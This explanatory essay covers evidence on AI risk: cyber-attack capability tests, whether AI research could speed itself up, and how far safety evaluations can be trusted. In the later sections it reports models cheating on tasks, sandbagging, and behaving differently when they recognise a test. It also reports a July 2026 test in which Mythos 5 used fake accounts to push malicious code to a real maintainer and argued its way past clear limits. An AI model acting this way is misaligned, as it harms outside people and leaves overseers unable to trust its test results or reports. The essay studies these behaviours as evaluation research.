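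In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That network was small and weakly defended, and the model started with access to it. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest one every time they completed a run. The network in this simulation had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the public versions might not do the same.

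### The attacks of autumn 2026

By then, criminals and other attackers were using AI against real targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had predicted, in an assessment of the years to 2027, that AI tools would very probably enable more states and other groups to break into computer systems. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months.

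By late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen an increase to match the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering.

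Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgment that the attackers were using no new weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) dated the problem slightly earlier. In a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it said that attackers had been misusing an open-source security-testing tool since at least August, and that people with very little technical skill could use it against several targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on 5 December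 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. That week the US cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

### Did the tests give useful warning?

The warnings were right about the direction of change. AISI found in 2025 that models were starting to complete expert-level cyber tasks, and before attacks increased, governments warned that more people would gain access to such skills. An organisation that acted on the June warning had about two months to improve its security before the earliest misuse described in the FBI's alert. Most people heard about that misuse later.

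The tests were less useful for predicting what the attacks would look like. AISI measured whether the most advanced models could break into a network on their own with safeguards off. The attackers the NCSC described targeted familiar weaknesses with ready-made tools and either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Testing how much these cheaper systems helped an unskilled attacker might have better predicted the attacks of autumn 2026.

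AISI's results may still have indicated when attacks would increase. According to AISI, open models are four to eight months behind the most advanced ones. Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in April, so open models would have reached a similar level between August and December, when the attacks increased. That could be a coincidence, since attackers using known weaknesses may not have needed such a capable model. If the lag stays the same, open models could match the December result between April and August 2027.

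The timing of the announcements also shows how slowly real-world evidence can arrive. If the NCSC's later account is right, AI-assisted attacks were already increasing in September and October, while officials were saying that they had not seen the rise they expected. Both statements could be true, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without raising the total number of attacks. But anyone who concluded from the lack of reported attacks in September that the tests had exaggerated the danger would have been proved wrong within two months.

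### Frequent attacks and catastrophic ones

More attacks do not necessarily bring a catastrophe closer. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm could mean losses of more than $100 billion, and the theft of 67,000 people's details falls far short of that. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI has not named victims or said how many incidents there were. In November the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026).

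Whether the number of attacks matters depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose attackers make 10,000 serious attempts a year, and each has a one in ten million chance of setting off a disaster, perhaps by happening to hit a system that many others depend on. The annual risk is then about 0.1 per cent. If AI makes attacks so easy that there are a hundred times as many, the risk rises to almost 10 per cent, even though each attack is no more dangerous than before. But if a disaster requires a skilled team to spend months inside a well-defended power network, a million easy attacks may add almost nothing to the risk.

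AISI's tests are more relevant to the skilled attack, so the December result is more worrying than the autumn's thefts. It shows that a model can find its own way through a network with some real protection. But a power company also has staff who may notice an intruder and shut it out, and physical equipment that may keep working after its computers fail. In May AISI said it planned to add active defences to its simulations, because its earlier results could not show how well models would do against real defended systems.

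## 2024 to 2026: measuring whether AI research could speed itself up

Some researchers think AI progress could sustain itself, as a chain reaction in uranium does. AI systems that could do AI research would build better systems, which would do the research even faster. If AI did every step, progress might keep accelerating without further human input. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or a software intelligence explosion when it happens through better software alone. Leading AI companies already use AI throughout their research, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way.

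### How the feedback would work

Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. But improvements usually get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more work than the last.

Whether AI research could speed itself up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total relevant research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

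Suppose r is 1.2. Cumulative effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for software efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.38 times as much work and about 1.19 times as long.

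These small differences add up. For illustration, the table uses a first doubling time of four months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 8 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 2 years |
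| 3.6 | 39% shorter | About 10 months |

Real software would eventually approach a limit, which this simple formula leaves out.

### Estimates of r

The lowest and highest values in the table come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, which puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. The researchers compared the growth of human work on AI with the pace of software improvement, then adjusted the result for shortages of computing power and for automated researchers becoming smarter over time.

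They also estimated how much the research would initially speed up when AI takes it over. Their median estimate was 8 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32 times.

The researchers call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". One reader worried that the paper's formal presentation would make the estimates look like better evidence than they are. The worry is fair, because the range for r allows anything from rapid acceleration to near standstill.

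Estimates for particular kinds of AI are also too wide to settle the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A lot of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it. According to the essay, researchers also have only very imperfect measures of both the effort put into software and the resulting improvement.

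For example, suppose software became 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings. If cumulative effort grew tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings, r is 1.2. If it actually grew 32-fold, or five doublings, r is 0.8. Misjudging the growth in effort by a factor of about three would therefore give the wrong answer about whether progress accelerates. This mistake is easy to make because it is unclear how to count a brilliant researcher, an average one and a large computer experiment on the same scale.

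There is little good data for checking the result. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the returns to research in several areas of software, including computer chess. It found that few areas have frequent records of how their software improved.

### When experiments set the pace

The main objection to the model is that AI research takes computing power as well as thinking time. Researchers have to test their ideas by training and running AI systems, and in the model the supply of chips is fixed. If experiments take up half of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed.

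*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also published by Forethought, replies that better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the same chips can run more tests and the bottleneck eases as the software improves.

This is a good answer if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but a weaker one if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Researchers would then have to test ideas on the largest models they could train, and might use up each gain in efficiency on a bigger experiment. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the adjustment for computing power in Forethought's estimate of r has to rely on judgment.

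### Longer tasks and faster programmers

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, reached about 12 hours, which METR revised down from 14.5 after correcting a mistake in its analysis.

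According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data as of October 2026 showed task length doubling about every 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, task length grows about sevenfold in a year. The earlier doubling time was about seven months.

AI performance is also hardest to measure on the longest tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones. Reviewers later judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, because models had found ways to score without properly doing the work.

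Even a perfect measurement of task length would not give a value for r, because AI companies have been buying more chips and hiring more researchers, which could have sped up progress without any feedback from AI. Estimating r requires separating the effect of better software from the effect of these extra resources.

Productivity studies look more directly at whether AI helps people work. In a randomised trial published in 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools in that trial are now very old, and a follow-up suggested that newer ones saved time. However, many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

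The 2025 trial is still a reason to be cautious about people's impressions of their own speed. Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* reports that 130 Anthropic employees, when surveyed, typically estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

The volume of code is an even worse measure of productivity. Anthropic said that an eightfold increase in its own code output almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain.

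### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish the share of their research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

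This estimate is closer to the quantity in the model than a benchmark score is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have actually automated AI research. But the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and on someone's judgment of what counts as leading a piece of work. The sharp rise since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

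The share is also hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. It would be smaller if people spent a lot of time checking Claude's work.

Full automation would also require AI to choose what to work on. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

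### An outside look at Anthropic

METR conducted the most thorough outside assessment so far, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

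METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

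Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds roughly 0.8 to the old rate of 1 and other causes add 0.2. METR was very unsure about the 80 per cent, and thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck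 that would stop further acceleration within a year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under Gregory Breit's censorship of fission research in 1940, physicists on a mailing list could at least criticise one another's results.

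Anthropic's public statement in August had been more cautious, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and described it as "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could easily have thought that the pace was still some way from doubling.

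Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew a much more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. METR's finding makes an early date more plausible, but a doubling of speed while people still direct most of the work is weak evidence of what would happen once they stopped. That would depend on r, and METR's assessment did not settle whether r is above 1.

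### Google's different answer

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research but humans remained involved.

The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is a much looser definition than a process that continues without people, and it is consistent with the October finding that humans remained involved. His claim is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration, unless AI's contribution grew quickly in a few weeks or only helped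 Google maintain its earlier pace.

Google and Anthropic may have reached different answers because their research is progressing differently or because they measured it differently. Neither company is neutral. Google has a reason to find no acceleration, because a developer that reports it invites stricter oversight. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that case. Outside evaluators would learn more if they could apply the same measurements at both companies.

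### Is r a threshold quantity like k?

In the model, r = 1 separates progress that accelerates from progress that slows, much as k = 1 separates a growing chain reaction from one that dies out. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can therefore agree on a number to look for. When r is below 1, progress slows but continues. Suppose that full automation immediately makes research eight times as fast, as in Forethought's median estimate, and that r is 0.8. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes longer than the last, but the pace returns to its pre-automation level only after twelve doublings, when software is about 4,000 times as efficient. For anyone worried about rapid change, the initial speedup therefore matters as well as r.

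The evidence for the two numbers is also very different. Fermi could estimate k from test piles too small to sustain a reaction. Researchers infer r from trends in years when people did the research and companies kept adding chips, then apply it to a situation in which AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed.

The value may also fall as researchers use up the easiest improvements, or rise if more capable systems find ideas that people would miss. When purer materials changed k, Fermi's group could build another pile and measure the new value.

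Researchers have not agreed on an experiment that would do the same for r. A company could fix the computing power available for a research problem, give its AI researchers different amounts of working time, and measure how much the software improved. This would help show how soon experiments become the bottleneck. But the result would apply only to current systems and one problem, and the company might well keep it secret. In theory r has a threshold, but nobody can yet measure r well enough to say which side of the threshold it is on.

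### Fast progress and catastrophic capability

A reliable measurement of r above 1 would mean that software efficiency could grow faster and faster for a time. It would not by itself show that AI could cause a catastrophe, because researchers would still not know whether the resulting systems could help a novice make a biological weapon or would try to escape human control. Most of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and models may improve more slowly at messier work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects even if its capabilities improve quickly.

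METR assessed the acceleration of AI research separately from the risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Faster progress leaves less time to find out what new models can do. If progress doubles in speed, evaluators who need six months to develop a test must prepare for models that would previously have been a year away. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. If it does, safety work could fall further behind even as AI speeds it up.

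## 2023 to 2026: how far evaluation results can be trusted, and who checks them

If evaluators have less time for each new model, they need results they can rely on. Bengio and colleagues have described an evaluation gap between tests and real use, and their International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models were more often recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before the model reached the public.

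### Finding a capability and failing to find one

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only reflect poor tools or too few attempts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a capability, and uses a test that detects it in 60 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly indicates it in 1 per cent of those that don't. A positive result would raise the evaluator's estimate to about 98 per cent, but a negative result would lower it only to about 29 per cent. If the test instead detected the capability in 95 per cent of the models that have it, a negative result would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent.

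A negative result is about as trustworthy as the test's record of detecting the capability in models that have it. Evaluators can check that record on models known to have the capability, so they can't check it for a capability that no AI has yet shown. Positive results can also be wrong. For example, METR's reviewers rejected some apparent successes on long tasks.

According to UK AISI, testing what a model tends to do is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do some of the work, so the test could not show whether they would have sabotaged the tasks they refused.

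### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI underestimated the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, partly because it had limited how much text the models could process.

Evaluators usually respond by removing such limits. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. If a model fails a task under those conditions, that is more convincing evidence that it can't do the task than a failure with the filters on. But the filters also protect other people from the model, and in July 2026 AISI had reason to regret turning some of them off.

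Even a thorough test goes out of date. Users may find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to better tools, so a model that fails at a task may succeed months later without further training.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* reports that no AI model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges in April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed nearly all of AISI's longest cyber tasks. If every model fails a test, evaluators cannot see which one is close to succeeding. They also cannot tell a model that just passes from one that could do far more once the test is saturated, meaning that the best models nearly always succeed.

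Evaluators can learn more from a very hard task by recording how far each attempt gets. The researchers did this in the laboratory trial with novices, where hardly anyone finished. When a test is saturated, evaluators have to build a harder one. AISI did this with its simulated networks, and OpenAI's models solved the hardest network within months.

Saturation weakens claims of safety more than claims of capability. A perfect score is still good evidence that a model has the tested ability. But a company that has relied on low scores to show that its models are below a capability threshold can no longer do so once the scores rise, even if the tasks are much easier than a real attack. This is one reason companies end up saying that they cannot rule out a danger.

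### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators often write their own scenarios or choose prompts that have caused trouble before, so their results are weak evidence of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about the use of a tool, and used the counts to predict how often the model would misbehave after release.

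They compared the predictions with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and tests built from difficult prompts did so in seven.

The replays predicted exact rates less accurately. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues predicted that one form of cheating would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it appeared in 35.2. They attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between the replay and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

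The method suits common faults but is much less useful for rare disasters, because an action that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear in the roughly 1.3 million conversations the team analysed. Williams and colleagues accept that evaluators still need difficult, artificial tests for such cases.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test, as students may when they know a teacher is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

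The effect can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, when an agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose made a large one, and a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from the true one. For example, a model that treats a safety test as a test of hacking skill might ignore a restriction that it would follow in an ordinary job. If this explanation is right, evaluators need to know how a model interprets the test's purpose, as well as whether it recognises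 that it is being tested.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task they could cheat on, sometimes adding a line that said the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The work took a couple of days and peralice called it very tentative, so it is better evidence of a change between these two models than of how often either cheats.

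Developers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. In an Anthropic system card quoted by Ivanov, researchers suppressed a pattern inside a model that was associated with recognising tests, and its misbehaviour increased moderately. The ordinary test results were therefore probably somewhat too favourable. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, which Ivanov guesses Apollo Research, an outside organisation testing the same model, did not have.

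### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers and colleagues tested whether people would notice. One team trained some of five models to underperform in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones.

Brief training on a correct answer brought back the hidden ability. It also improved some of the models that had not been holding back, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for assessing a capability, because the evaluator needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier failure. A more serious limit is that somebody has to supply correct answers, which evaluators can do for a mathematics test but not for a scientific problem that nobody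 has solved.

People had trained these models to underperform, so the study doesn't measure how often models would do so unprompted. It does show that a low score and a team of alert investigators are not enough to rule out underperformance.

### The incident of July 2026

The clearest case of a test going wrong came in July 2026, when AISI gave models a common type of security exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took 19 actions against outside people or organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

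In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the real target may use. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed and, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), nobody came to harm.

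Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the model had treated its actions as real. The most charitable explanation was that it had honestly mistaken real people for characters, in which case better information should have stopped the attack.

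Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue while another program imitated the internet, so that nothing could reach a real person. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

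After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding tool showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They hypothesise that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they had little information about the training.

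The replays are strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation. They also undermine evaluations that simply ask a model what it would do. Mythos 5 gave the right answer but didn't act on it, and most of the other models in the replays showed some version of the same gap between answer and behavior.

### Two explanations for better behaviour

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

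| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
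| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they were also much more likely to write, while working, that their behaviour might be under test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have learned to respect limits or to recognise this sort of test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the change to better training.

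The two explanations can produce the same attack rate. If a new model attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it did not recognise the test, but recognised the test 98 per cent of the time and then always held back, it would attack in 1.2 per cent of runs, almost exactly Opus 5's rate. A model that had truly improved might have the same rate, but only the first model would be dangerous in real work.

Looking only at runs in which a model did not mention being tested would help a little. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the runs in which it does not notice may differ from the rest in other ways.

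OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, attacked more often than their predecessors. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported this from tests before that model's public release. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have behaved better if it had treated the targets as real. The tests may therefore overstate the danger from GPT-6 Astra, whereas they may understate it for Anthropic's newer models.

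GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, and a more capable model with the same tendency might have gone ahead. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident strongly supports this, since Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. It gives less support for using rates from simulations as forecasts. The 60 per cent figure shows that the incident was not a fluke, but Mythos 5 went outside its task in only about 21 per cent of the original runs, and neither figure describes ordinary customer use with safeguards on.

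### A cancelled release

Uncertain results can still change what a company does. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

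*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Even if a test exaggerates bad behaviour in all models, comparing two models on it can still be useful, provided they interpret the test in much the same way.

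OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 deserves some credit because the company gave up a launch. But a company that only requires a new model to do no worse than the last one can keep an unsatisfactory standard indefinitely. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, attacked outside targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

After incidents outside formal tests with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI also paused the model's use inside the company and built new evaluations based on them. It found that improving the model's results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Most tests lack this kind of check against real use, though OpenAI needed real failures to construct it.

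### Who asks, who looks and who decides

In 1941 the reviewers of the uranium bomb project did not run it, though some had a stake in it. Lyman Briggs and Vannevar Bush chose the first questions. The Academy's committee saw the American measurements and a good deal of British work, and British physicists had made their own calculations. Bush and President Roosevelt then decided what to do. An AI company usually chooses the questions, runs the tests, reviews the results and decides what to do about its own models, although others examine part of the evidence.

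| Reviewer | Who chooses the question | What the reviewers can see | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The company | Its models, training and internal data | Yes |
| AISI | AISI, for its own tests | Models to which companies give it access, sometimes before release | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers | Mainly published research | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The panel, within a mandate from the General Assembly | Existing research | No |

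The incentives have also reversed. In 1941 a finding that the bomb would work brought more money and work to the people who had argued for it, so outsiders had reason to check whether they were overconfident. An AI company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product or pay for safeguards, so outsiders now have more reason to check whether the company is too skeptical. The company may also set the threshold, and can reword it when a model comes close.

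A government institute has less to lose from bad news than a developer does. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published an unfavourable finding. It also disclosed that it had failed to contain a test. But it depends on companies for early access, and it cannot block a release because it is a research organisation within a government department.

The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's evidence. It is useful because it is broad enough to show governments where specialists from many countries agree. It includes no new tests, so it cannot settle whether a particular model is safe to release.

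In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Their main task is to write an annual summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, for a dialogue among governments whose first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel gives countries without an AI industry a more direct part in the assessment, but it does not give anyone access to unreleased models.

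### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a released model, and many people do. Peralice needed no permission from Anthropic to run a small experiment, and another researcher could repeat it while the model remained available.

Outsiders have far less access to the evidence that matters most before a release. To repeat AISI's investigation, they would need versions of the models without cyber safeguards, the full text of the models' reasoning, and the original transcripts. AISI and Anthropic let only a few of their own researchers read the unredacted transcripts, and let a larger group read a redacted version. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. This is better than having only the company's account, but other researchers still have to rely on the groups that the holders of the evidence choose.

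Some of the secrecy protects users. OpenAI points out that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, but that companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues found that conversations from a public collection gave useful but weaker predictions. Commercial secrets are harder to work around, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

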